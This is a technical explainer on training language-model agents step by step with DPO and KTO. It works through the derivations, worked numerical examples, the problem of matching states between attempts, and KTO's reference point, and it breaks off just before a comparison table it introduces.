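# KTO and DPO for training language-model agents step by step: scoring single actions or comparing pairs

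## What does it mean to train an agent on its individual steps?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are methods for improving a language model after its initial training. DPO learns from pairs of responses in which one is judged better than the other, while KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. DPO appeared in 2023 and KTO in 2024, when most such work dealt with chat, where a person asks something and the model answers once.

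Language models now also work as agents, which take many actions in a row on one task. A developer who wants to use DPO or KTO on an agent has to decide whether the response is the whole attempt at the task or each action within it. Training on individual steps means treating each action as a separate response with its own feedback.

### The agent as a policy

A language-model agent consists of a model and software that lets the model act. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and describes a loop in which the harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out on real files or applications and adds the result to the record for the next decision.

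To write down DPO or KTO for such a loop, one needs names for its parts, and Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, supply a standard set. The *state* is everything the agent has before it when it chooses: the task, the history of its actions and the latest result. An *action*, or step, is one output of the agent in one state, such as a click or a tool call, together with any reasoning the agent writes before it. The environment replies with an *observation*, for instance a new screenshot or the output of a program. The next state is the old one with the action and the observation added to it:

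sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes those probabilities.

The simplest way to change them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects outputs worth imitating and raises the model's probability of producing them. SFT makes no use of bad outputs. DPO and KTO do use them, and so can push probabilities down as well as up. To stop the model from drifting too far in the process, both methods keep a frozen copy of it from before training, the *reference policy*, and measure every change against that copy. For a single action the measure is the *log-ratio*:

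log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy in training gives to action a in state s, and π_ref(a | s) is the reference policy's probability for the same action. If training has raised an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, its log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. If training has cut it from 0.10 to 0.05, the log-ratio is about −0.7, and if the probability hasn't changed, the log-ratio is zero. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that the log-ratio times a constant β acts as an implicit reward. The more training has raised an action's probability, the higher its implicit reward. The developer sets β to control how closely the policy stays to the reference.

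The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the policy's overall drift in a state by averaging the log-ratio over the actions that the policy in training would take. Suppose the reference policy presses either of two buttons equally often, and the trained policy presses the first one 80% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two policies agreed. For agents, Xiong and colleagues add up the KL divergence over all the steps of a trajectory and subtract a multiple of the total from the score that training tries to maximise. They also mask the observations out of the training calculation, since the environment produced that text, not the agent.

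### One attempt and three kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename report.txt to final.txt, and the agent takes four actions. It opens the folder. It then clicks on the wrong file, notes.txt, which opens in an editor. It notices the mistake and closes the editor, which returns it to the folder. Finally, it uses its rename tool on report.txt, and the attempt succeeds.

| Action | Outcome label, copied to every action | Per-action label | What a matched pair would require |
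|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the folder | good | good | a worse first action |
| 2. Clicks on the wrong file | good | bad | a better action with the folder open and no mistake made yet |
| 3. Closes the wrong file | good | good | a worse action with the wrong file open |
| 4. Renames the right file | good | good | a worse action after the mistake and its repair |

An *outcome label* is a single mark on the whole trajectory, here a success. A developer with only this label can still train on steps by copying it to each one, but the wrong click is then labeled good. A *per-action label* marks one action as good or bad without comparing it to another action.

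A *matched pair* is a better and a worse action from the same state. The attempt above contains none, because the agent acted only once in each state. To get a pair for the second action, someone has to find or create another case where the agent faced the open folder in the same state and did something else. Whole attempts are much easier to pair, since any two attempts at one task start from the same state. Xiong and colleagues work with whole trajectories, and they distinguish this from the step-level approach, which treats the attempt so far as a fixed prompt and compares only the next action.

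Labeling individual actions is difficult because it requires a definition of a good action. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test from the Youtu-Agent Team for models that judge computer-use agents, calls an action correct if it raises the chance of eventual success, incorrect if it lowers that chance, and redundant if it leaves it unchanged. Suppose the agent would finish the job nine times in ten from the open folder but only eight times in ten with the wrong file open, perhaps because it sometimes edits that file by accident. Clicking on the wrong file is then incorrect, and closing the editor is correct because it brings the chance back to nine in ten. If the agent always repaired such mistakes, though, the click wouldn't change its chance of success and would only be redundant.

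Other groups judge steps differently. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) have people mark each step of a tool-using agent as +1, 0 or −1. Reasonable exploration that leads nowhere gets 0, and a step that spots and corrects an earlier error gets +1. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) flag steps in successful coding runs that the agent later reverted. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do not count a recovered mistake as an error. The wrong click would therefore be bad under some of these schemes and acceptable under others, and an agent would learn different things from them.

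### Credit assignment

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome. It gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts typical agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns. If the only feedback is that the attempt failed, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

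Fan and colleagues provide the most direct count of how often good and bad actions mix within a trajectory. They collected 1,000 trajectories from five models on four sets of tasks, and pairs of annotators labelled all 8,509 steps, agreeing on 89.1% of them. In successful trajectories, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were incorrect, depending on the set of tasks. On the customer-service tasks, where successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, 8.0% were incorrect, or about one wrong step per success. In failed trajectories, between 25.5% and 64.3% of steps were correct. These last figures are probably on the low side, because the annotators also marked as incorrect any later step that depended on an earlier error, until the agent fixed the error or moved on to something unrelated.

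Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2,790 trajectories from agents that research questions on the web. They divided each trajectory into spans, short stretches of work towards one local aim, and found at least one harmful span in 36.9% of the successful trajectories. They did not count mistakes the agent recovered from, so these errors affected the path to the answer even though the answer was right. For computer use, the setting of the file example, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 278 tasks whose outcome was hard to judge, as described in *SeekJudge*. Only about one step in ten was an error.

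An outcome label carries some information about a trajectory's steps, but it isn't a reliable guide to whether any particular step was correct. In the counts by Fan and colleagues, the share of incorrect steps was at least four times as high in failures as in successes on every set of tasks. *CUARewardBench* therefore goes too far in calling the success of a trajectory and the correctness of its steps "orthogonal", if that means unrelated.

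This matters for the two most common ways of training agents, which Fan and colleagues describe as SFT on successful trajectories and reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome. SFT on the renaming attempt would teach the agent to click on notes.txt and then close it. SFT also discards every failed attempt, including any correct steps in it. Reinforcement learning can use failed attempts, but if it applies one reward to a whole attempt, it makes every action in it more likely or every action less likely.

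Copying an attempt's outcome label to every action is crude but defensible. Wrong clicks turn up in failed attempts more often than right clicks do, so over enough attempts the copied label counts against them more often, and the errors partly average out. Zhang accepts that giving every part of an attempt the same credit is a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. Tasks with more actions need more attempts for the errors to average out, because each action has less influence on the result. The case for feedback on single steps is therefore strongest for long tasks, and for developers who cannot run each task many times.

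### Why two attempts rarely reach the same state

Feedback on single steps could come as pairs or as labels. Pairs are awkward because a state includes the history, so two attempts share their tenth state only if their first nine actions and observations were identical. If two attempts had a 50% chance of producing the same output at each step, and the environment always responded in the same way, they would share the tenth state only once in 512 times. Agents usually write some reasoning before they act, and two samples of free text seldom match word for word, so the real chance is generally far lower.

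He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how quickly matches between steps disappear as the definition of "the same situation" gets stricter. They trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with eight attempts at each task. They then counted the steps that had at least one match under each definition.

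| What has to agree | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| The current situation only | 97% | 90% |
| Also the one before it | 77% | 59% |
| Also the two before it | 54% | 40% |
| Also the three before it | 34% | 21% |
| Also the four before it | 19% | 9% |

The history in this count includes only earlier situations in the game, not what the agent wrote, so the shares would be lower still under the full definition of a state. *PGPO* (2026), another study of training on ALFWorld, supports the top row. It found that only 3.2% of actions were alone in their situation.

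Matching actions on the current situation alone ignores differences in the agent's history. In the renaming attempt, the folder is on the screen before the second action and again before the fourth, and the agent chose badly the first time and well the second. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compare such choices as if the agent had made them in the same state. In their example from WebShop, an agent picks the wrong item, goes back to the search results and picks the right one. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026) gives conditions under which a detour does no harm to such matching, chiefly that the environment is deterministic and the detour brings it back to exactly where it was. But even when the environment is the same, the agent's own state in the renaming attempt is different the second time, because its history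 now includes opening notes.txt and finding that it was the wrong file.

It is less clear whether the difference matters in practice. A study by He and colleagues found that comparing actions with different histories biases the estimate of how good each action is. Their own method gives more weight to comparisons with a longer shared history. When the agent could remember four earlier steps, it beat the method of Feng and colleagues by an average of 2.72 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.13 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training failed when they used only the steps whose remembered history matched exactly. These are reinforcement-learning results, so they do not show how well DPO would work with loosely matched pairs, but they suggest that in games where situations recur, a loose match is better than hardly any data.

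In other tasks there may be nothing to match on. *A^2Agent* (2026), which covers agents that search a code repository, points out that the repository stays the same throughout, so states differ only in their accumulated history.

The remaining option is to recreate a state and let the agent act again. Zhang explains that feeding the old transcript back to the model is not enough, because this does not restore the environment. For example, if the agent had opened a folder, the transcript would show it as open, but the folder itself would not be reopened. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restored the environment for a coding agent by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the system and checking every result against the original. This worked for 70 of 94 trajectories, and the others failed because their programs printed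 values that changed from run to run. Recreating states also takes time and computing power, and Feng and colleagues consider that trying new actions from every state would take too many resources to be practical.

DPO trains an agent on direct comparisons between two actions in the same state, so the developer has to find or make a second action for every state the agent is to learn from. KTO doesn't need a second action because it trains on a label for each recorded action, but the developer then has to rely on a judgment of each action by itself.

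## How does DPO learn from comparisons, and why must both responses share a state?

DPO needs two actions from the same state because its derivation drops a quantity that is the same for every action within a state but differs between states. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starting from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They wrote about prompts and responses, which for an agent are states and actions.

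### From a reward to a loss

The derivation assumes that each action a in state s has some reward r(s, a), which nobody needs to know yet. The aim is a policy that earns a high reward on average without drifting far from the reference policy:

maximise: average of r(s, a) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution for any reward:

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

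The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward. The results no longer add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their total, which mathematicians call the *partition function*:

Z(s) = sum over all actions a of π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β)

We can check the solution by solving it for r(s, a) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the objective's maximum in a state is β log Z(s), reached at π = π_opt.

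Solving for the reward gives the equation on which DPO rests:

r(s, a) = β log [ π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] + β log Z(s)

The first part is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. The second part is a problem, because Z(s) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues remove it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻,

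P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻ in state s) = σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(s), so it disappears when one subtracts them. DPO then puts the policy in training in the place of π_opt and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With ρ(s, a) for the log-ratio, the loss on one pair is

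loss = −log σ( β × [ ρ(s, a⁺) − ρ(s, a⁻) ] )

The quantity inside σ is the *margin*. It is positive when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair correctly.

In theory, losing Z(s) does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward in a state changes neither the preferences between actions there nor the optimal policy. We can't tell from comparisons within a state whether the state itself is promising or hopeless, but the agent can choose its next action without that information.

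The rest of the derivation is more idealised, because it assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), who train only a small add-on to a frozen model in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, note that such a restricted model may never reach the optimal policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, the ideal solution can be the same whichever responses the developer sampled for comparison. That is not true of preferences in general, for example when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

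In agent training, a fixed rule often decides which action is better. If the rule always prefers the good action, the implied preference is 100%, which σ approaches but never reaches. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and β no longer determines where training should stop. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues also label their pairs by a fixed rule, and they use the Bradley-Terry formula only to fit the policy, not to describe how anyone chooses.

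### Pairs from different states

If the better action comes from state s and the worse one from another state s′, the difference in rewards contains an extra term, β × [log Z(s) − log Z(s′)], where Z is the partition function. DPO's loss omits this term, which amounts to assuming that Z(s) and Z(s′) are equal.

A small example shows how much this matters. Let β be 1, and let a good action have a reward of 1 and a bad one a reward of 0. In an easy state, the reference policy acts well with probability 0.9. In a hard state, it acts well with probability 0.1. Then

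log Z(easy) = log(0.9 × e + 0.1) = 0.935

log Z(hard) = log(0.1 × e + 0.9) = 0.159

| State and action | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Optimal log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good | 1 | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.065 |
| Easy, bad | 0 | 0.100 | 0.039 | −0.935 |
| Hard, good | 1 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.841 |
| Hard, bad | 0 | 0.900 | 0.768 | −0.159 |

Within each state, the two log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. The good action in the easy state and the bad action in the hard state also have rewards that differ by 1, but their log-ratios differ by only 0.224. The shortfall of 0.776 is the difference between the two states' values of log Z. The reference policy nearly always chooses the good action in the easy state, so that action's probability can rise only slightly and its log-ratio stays small.

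If a developer trains with DPO on this pair anyway, training pushes the policy past the optimum. A reward difference of 1 implies that the good action is preferred 73% of the time, but the optimal log-ratios imply only 56%, so DPO keeps widening the gap between the log-ratios toward 1. The good action's log-ratio cannot exceed 0.105, its value when the action's probability is 1, so most of the change must come from the hard state. For the gap to reach 1, the bad action's probability there must fall to 37% or less, although the right balance between reward and drift would leave it at 77%. The opposite pair, a good action in the hard state and a bad one in the easy state, has an optimal gap of 1.776, so training toward a gap of 1 changes the policy too little.

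DPO favours the good action in this example, but with more than two levels of reward it can favour the wrong one. Suppose the best action available in the hard state has a reward of only 0.5, and the reference policy still takes it 10% of the time. Its optimal log-ratio is 0.437, compared with 0.065 for the good action in the easy state, which has a higher reward. If a developer pairs these two actions and marks the hard-state action as worse, DPO will lower the probability of the best action available in that state.

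*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs from different prompts in ordinary chat, comparing each preferred response with every rejected response in the same training batch. A language model then judged the trained models' responses against the preferred responses in the test data. Ordinary DPO won 72.3% of these comparisons. Using all the cross-prompt pairs with equal weight lowered the win rate to 68.4%, while giving more weight to pairs with similar prompts raised it to 78.5%. The drop fits the theory, but the missing Z may not be the only cause, because the paper's equal weighting also divides each margin by the number of rejected responses in the batch, which has the same effect inside σ as lowering β.

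Their better result depends on the assumption that similar prompts have similar values of Z. This is reasonable for two questions about photosynthesis but riskier for agents, because one line in a long history, such as a message that the login has expired, can make an easy state hard while leaving the text almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z as a limitation.

Pairing responses avoids the need to estimate Z. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe β log Z(s) as the value of the state and show that the implicit reward of an action under the optimal policy equals its reward minus that value. The value cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when there is only one response, so they train a second network to estimate it. KTO also learns from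 single responses, so it needs another way to account for this value.

### What one training step does

Training changes the model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that direction is

β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(a⁺ | s) − ∇ log π(a⁻ | s) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore makes the better action more likely and the worse action less likely, and the factor in front sets how large this update is. The factor is close to β when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and close to zero when it ranks the pair confidently right.

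With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, every pair starts training with a weight of 0.05, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and every log-ratio is zero. Suppose that later the good action in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the bad one +30. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − 30) = −2.8, and the weight is 0.1 × σ(2.8) = 0.094, close to the maximum of 0.1. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.006. A log-ratio of 30 is plausible because an action's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one by one. A 300-token action has a log-ratio of about 30 if training has made each token about 10% more likely.

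Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. Without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already very unlikely, and nothing limits how much this damages the model's other output.

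The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, another weakness that the weight does not fix. Log-ratios of +10 and 0 give the same loss as −1 and −11, although at −1 the good action has become less than half as likely as before. Lambert reports that the probabilities of both responses tend to fall in practice, with that of the rejected response falling further. For this reason, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a policy's accuracy at ranking pairs does not establish that it generates better responses.

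*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the missing partition function. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the two compared responses lose between them must go to other responses, and DPO's loss has no term for those. In the renaming task, training on a pair that ranks opening the right file above opening the wrong one could make both actions less likely and a third action, one that appears in no comparison, more likely.

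Xiong and colleagues ran into this when they trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 10⁻⁶, the models' reasoning collapsed after a few steps. They explain that as a rejected response becomes very unlikely, its part of the gradient grows until it outweighs the part that supports the preferred response. They avoided the collapse by cutting the learning rate to less than half and comparing responses written by the current model, since these start with a reasonably high probability.

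### Comparing whole attempts

Two attempts at one task always share their first state, so a developer can satisfy DPO's requirement by comparing whole trajectories. It is less obvious whether the mathematics still works, because the agent passes through many later states, each with its own Z. Xiong and colleagues worked out when it does and called the resulting method multi-turn DPO (M-DPO).

An action in the middle of an attempt may have no reward of its own, and what matters is how well the attempt can go from there. Let V(s) be the best score the agent can expect from state s onwards, after subtracting the price of drift. As before, this equals β log Z(s), except that Z now uses the expected future score of each action in place of an immediate reward. For an attempt with two actions and a final score u, the reward equation applies once to each action under the optimal policy:

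expected V(s₂) = β ρ₁ + V(s₁)

u = β ρ₂ + V(s₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the log-ratios of the two actions, and the expectation in the first line covers all the replies that the environment might give to the first action. Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

u = β (ρ₁ + ρ₂) + V(s₁) + [ V(s₂) − expected V(s₂) ]

Longer attempts work the same way. The sum telescopes, which means that the value of each later state enters once with a plus sign and once, as an expectation, with a minus sign. If the environment is deterministic, the expected value of the next state is its actual value, and the leftover term in square brackets is zero. Only V(s₁) remains, and it cancels between two attempts that start from the same prompt. The loss is then

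loss = −log σ( β × [ sum of ρ over the better attempt − sum of ρ over the worse attempt ] )

This has the form of ordinary DPO, with sums of log-ratios in place of single ones. *From r to Q* (2024) had already given a similar derivation for single tokens, where the next state is always the old text plus the new token. *2D-DPO* (2024) writes the result as the value of the first state plus β times the summed log-ratios.

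The telescoping sum removes the later partition functions whenever the environment is deterministic. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) therefore make too broad a claim in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* when they argue that the partition function cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the current state. Their claim is true if one applies the single-turn equation separately to the immediate reward of every step.

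Shi and colleagues change the objective to penalise drift in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action. This gives a single Z for all states, and they normalise for length so that Z cancels between attempts with different numbers of steps. The resulting loss gives earlier actions more weight. If future rewards shrink by 10% per step, the first action of a ten-step attempt has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. They acknowledge that no loss of this kind is rigorous in every changing environment, but call theirs a good approximation.

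M-DPO also depends on masking the observations. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy, so they cancel in the log-ratio. But a language model also assigns probabilities to the text of an observation, and these change during training. If training makes each token of a 200-token printout 1% more likely, the printout adds about 2 to the attempt's log-ratio. Xiong and colleagues trained four models with and without masking, and masking gave better average results on all four.

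Comparing whole attempts brings back the credit-assignment problem, because M-DPO makes every action in the better attempt more likely and every action in the worse one less likely. The only exception is a shared opening, where identical actions in identical states cancel. Suppose the successful renaming attempt is paired with a worse one that also opened the folder but then gave up. Opening the folder cancels, but the wrong click on notes.txt in the successful attempt becomes more likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) accordingly describes DPO on whole trajectories as coarse supervision.

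### When the environment's replies depend on chance

The leftover term is the cross-state error in another form. Suppose an agent asks a customer a question, and the answer is equally likely to lead to the easy state or the hard state from the earlier example. The states' values are 0.935 and 0.159, which average 0.547, so the leftover term is +0.388 for an attempt that lands in the easy state and −0.388 for one that lands in the hard state.

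When we pair an attempt that reached the easy state and succeeded with one that reached the hard state and failed, the first action cancels because it is the same in both. Under the optimal policy, the remaining log-ratios differ by 0.224 and the leftover terms by 0.776, which add up to the true difference of 1. M-DPO ignores the 0.776 and attributes the whole difference to the agent's actions, although most of it came from the customer's answer.

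More data won't necessarily remove this error. The leftover term averages zero over all attempts, but successful attempts are more likely to have been lucky, so choosing pairs by outcome biases it in one direction. Its size depends on how much chance can change the agent's prospects. Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, it is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. A program that prints a different timestamp on each run changes the state but hardly affects its value, so it adds little error, whereas a customer who may or may not reveal the one fact the agent needs can add a lot.

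Xiong and colleagues therefore limit M-DPO to settings like their own, where the history determines what the Python interpreter returns. They say that the loss is biased when a person or another language model supplies the replies, and that the method does not directly apply to agents facing "dynamic opponents". These limits cover customer service, negotiation and any game in which other players decide whether to believe the agent. M-DPO might still improve an agent in such a setting, because a biased loss can push it in roughly the right direction, but the derivation no longer justifies using the method there, and their experiments don't test it.

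To fix this, they suggest training a value network to estimate V(s), using its estimates to calculate the leftover term, and adding that term to the margin. They leave this for future work and note that it blurs the line between DPO and conventional reinforcement learning. The developer would again have to train a second network, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

Comparing two single actions in the same state avoids the leftover term even when the environment is random, because the equation for a single action already averages over the environment's possible replies and V(s) cancels as before. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a training set of 1,150 such pairs for tool-using agents. The outcome of the full continuation determines which action was better, but only the two differing actions enter the loss.

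Chance can still affect the label, because a customer may happen to give an unhelpful answer to a good question. To judge the two actions fairly, the developer has to return to the same state and try each action several times. This is possible with a simulated customer, but a real customer will remember the first attempt.

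## How does KTO score one action at a time?

KTO raises the probability of actions labelled good and lowers the probability of actions labelled bad. It sets the size of each change by comparing the action's log-ratio with a *reference point*, z0, which estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy.

### From gambles to language models

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between uncertain sums of money. According to the theory, people value an outcome by how much they gain or lose relative to some reference point, such as what they own now. In the 1992 version, an outcome z has the value

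(z − z0)^α if it is a gain

−λ × (z0 − z)^α if it is a loss

Tversky and Kahneman offered people gambles and asked what guaranteed sum they would accept instead. The median answers implied α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a gain of $200 only 105.9, because each further dollar adds less. This is *diminishing sensitivity*. A loss of $100 is worth −129.5, over twice the magnitude of the equal gain, which is *loss aversion*. Someone with these values who gave winning and losing equal weight would turn down a coin toss to win or lose $100.

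*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-ratio instead of money as the quantity being valued. It keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity, but replaces the power function with the logistic function σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions.

KTO keeps little of loss aversion. Its two weights, λ_D for desirable (good) outputs and λ_U for undesirable (bad) ones, are both 1 by default and depend on the label, not on whether the log-ratio is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money. When a program labels an agent's clicks, there is no human judgment to model, so the argument for using KTO on agents has to rest on how the loss behaves in training.

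### The loss for a good click and a bad click

With ρ(s, a) for the log-ratio, as before, KTO gives each labelled action a value:

value of a good action = λ_D × σ( β × [ ρ(s, a) − z0 ] )

value of a bad action = λ_U × σ( β × [ z0 − ρ(s, a) ] )

loss = average of (λ − value) over all labelled actions

In the last line, λ is whichever weight applies to the action. It only keeps the loss from going below zero.

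KTO can score a good click and a bad click from unrelated tasks without using either one to score the other. In this example, β = 0.1, z0 = 0.5 and both weights are 1. If training has tripled the good click's probability, its log-ratio is 1.1, its value is σ(0.06) = 0.515, and it adds 1 − 0.515 = 0.485 to the loss. If training has halved the bad click's probability, its log-ratio is −0.7, its value is σ(0.12) = 0.530, and it adds 1 − 0.530 = 0.470. The loss falls if the good click becomes more likely or the bad click becomes less likely.

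A good click with a log-ratio of 0.3 would have a value slightly below 0.5. Training has made that click more likely, but by less than the policy's general drift, so it counts as a loss under prospect theory.

The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens. A good action reaches a value of 0.95 when its log-ratio is about 30 above the reference point at β = 0.1, or about 3 above it at β = 1.

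Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO fits the same general scheme, with the rejected response as its reference point. The important difference for agents is that DPO's reference point always comes from the same state as the action, while KTO's usually does not.

### Estimating the reference point

In the definition, z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Measuring it properly would mean sampling new outputs from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the examples that the computer is already processing together, called a microbatch. They match each state with the next example's action, average the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations, and replace a negative average with zero:

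z0 ≈ max( 0, average of ρ(sᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) )

All examples in the microbatch share the same estimate. KTO deliberately pairs each state with another example's output, because the state's own output is in the data after someone judged it good or bad, so its log-ratio tends to be unusually high or low. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is still biased. Replacing negative averages with zero raises it, while a policy that has learned to avoid bad outputs in any context lowers it.

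Other groups calculate the reference point differently. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, use the average log-ratio of the batch's own matched examples, which avoids an extra pass through the model. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes KTO's reference point as an average over the good outputs only. Two experiments that report using KTO may therefore have used somewhat different losses.

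Training treats z0 as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for stability. A bad action's value rises with z0, so the formulas suggest that if gradients did flow through z0, training could lower the loss on bad actions by making the policy drift further on unrelated outputs.

Stopping the gradient through z0 weakens one of the paper's explanations of KTO. According to that explanation, a model that raises the probability of a good output in a blunt way also raises z0 and makes no progress, so it has to learn exactly what makes the output good. But without a gradient through z0, nothing in the update pushes the model to keep z0 low. If the log-ratio and z0 both rise by 10, their difference stays the same, and the next update pushes in the same direction as hard as before.

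### What the estimate means for short actions

The original experiments used chat responses. With an agent, a mismatched combination might be a click on "Submit" in a state where the screen shows a folder of files. Its log-ratio reflects how training has changed the model's general tendency to output that click, which has little to do with how far the model has drifted in either state. The order of the data also matters, because if a developer leaves the steps in their recorded order, the mismatched action is often the next step of the same attempt, which may be sensible even one state early.

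For short actions, an error in z0 does little harm. At β = 0.1, an error of 1 in z0 changes the input to σ by only 0.1, which alters the size of an update near the reference point by less than 1%. The error matters more when the agent writes a long passage of reasoning before each action, because log-ratios can then reach the tens. In the paper's test on chat data, fixing z0 at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 3.6 on a set of varied reasoning tasks. According to the paper, zero is acceptable when the developer has already run SFT on the same good outputs, because the estimate of z0 then approaches zero.

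The shortcut needs at least two examples in a microbatch. Ethayarajh and colleagues used 32 examples per update and recommend between 8 and 128. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends 16 to 128 per update, with at least 4 in each microbatch. It warns that a large total does not help if the microbatches are very small, because each one produces its own poor estimate of z0.

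This advice is hard to follow when training agents, because a state can include a very long history. *Bathys* (2026), which trains a search agent with KTO on whole trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, reports a microbatch size of 1. A microbatch with one example has no other output to mismatch with the prompt. *Bathys* defines its reference point as an average over the dataset, which would have to be calculated some other way.

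### Weighting good and bad labels

Good and bad labels are rarely equally common, so Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that the ratio of λ_D times the number of good examples to λ_U times the number of bad ones is between 1 and 1.5. Hugging Face gives a slightly narrower range, from 1 to 4/3. Both ranges favour good examples a little, the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and suggest favouring bad examples instead where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic text.

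In the computer-use tasks that Wan and colleagues labelled, about one step in ten was an error. With nine good steps for every bad one and λ_D = 1, the paper's rule puts λ_U between 6 and 9.

The weights have another effect, which matters when the same action in the same state is sometimes labelled good and sometimes bad. Let q be the share of good labels. The two kinds of label pull in opposite directions, and it follows from the loss that KTO raises the action's probability only if

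q × λ_D > (1 − q) × λ_U

With equal weights, the action must be labeled good more than half the time; with λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 9, it must be labeled good more than 90% of the time. Weights that exactly balance the two classes thus set the threshold at the share of good labels in the whole dataset, whatever state the action comes from.

### How strongly each action counts

For a good action, one update moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s), which makes the action more likely. For a bad action it moves them the opposite way. With u = β × [ρ(s, a) − z0], the size of the step is

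weight = λ × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u))

This weight is largest, at λβ/4, when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and shrinks towards zero as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. DPO's weight shrinks only when the policy already ranks a pair correctly. The table compares the two weights for a bad action, with β = 0.1, z0 = 0.5 and λ_U = 1. The DPO weights are for a pair whose good action has a log-ratio of +2.

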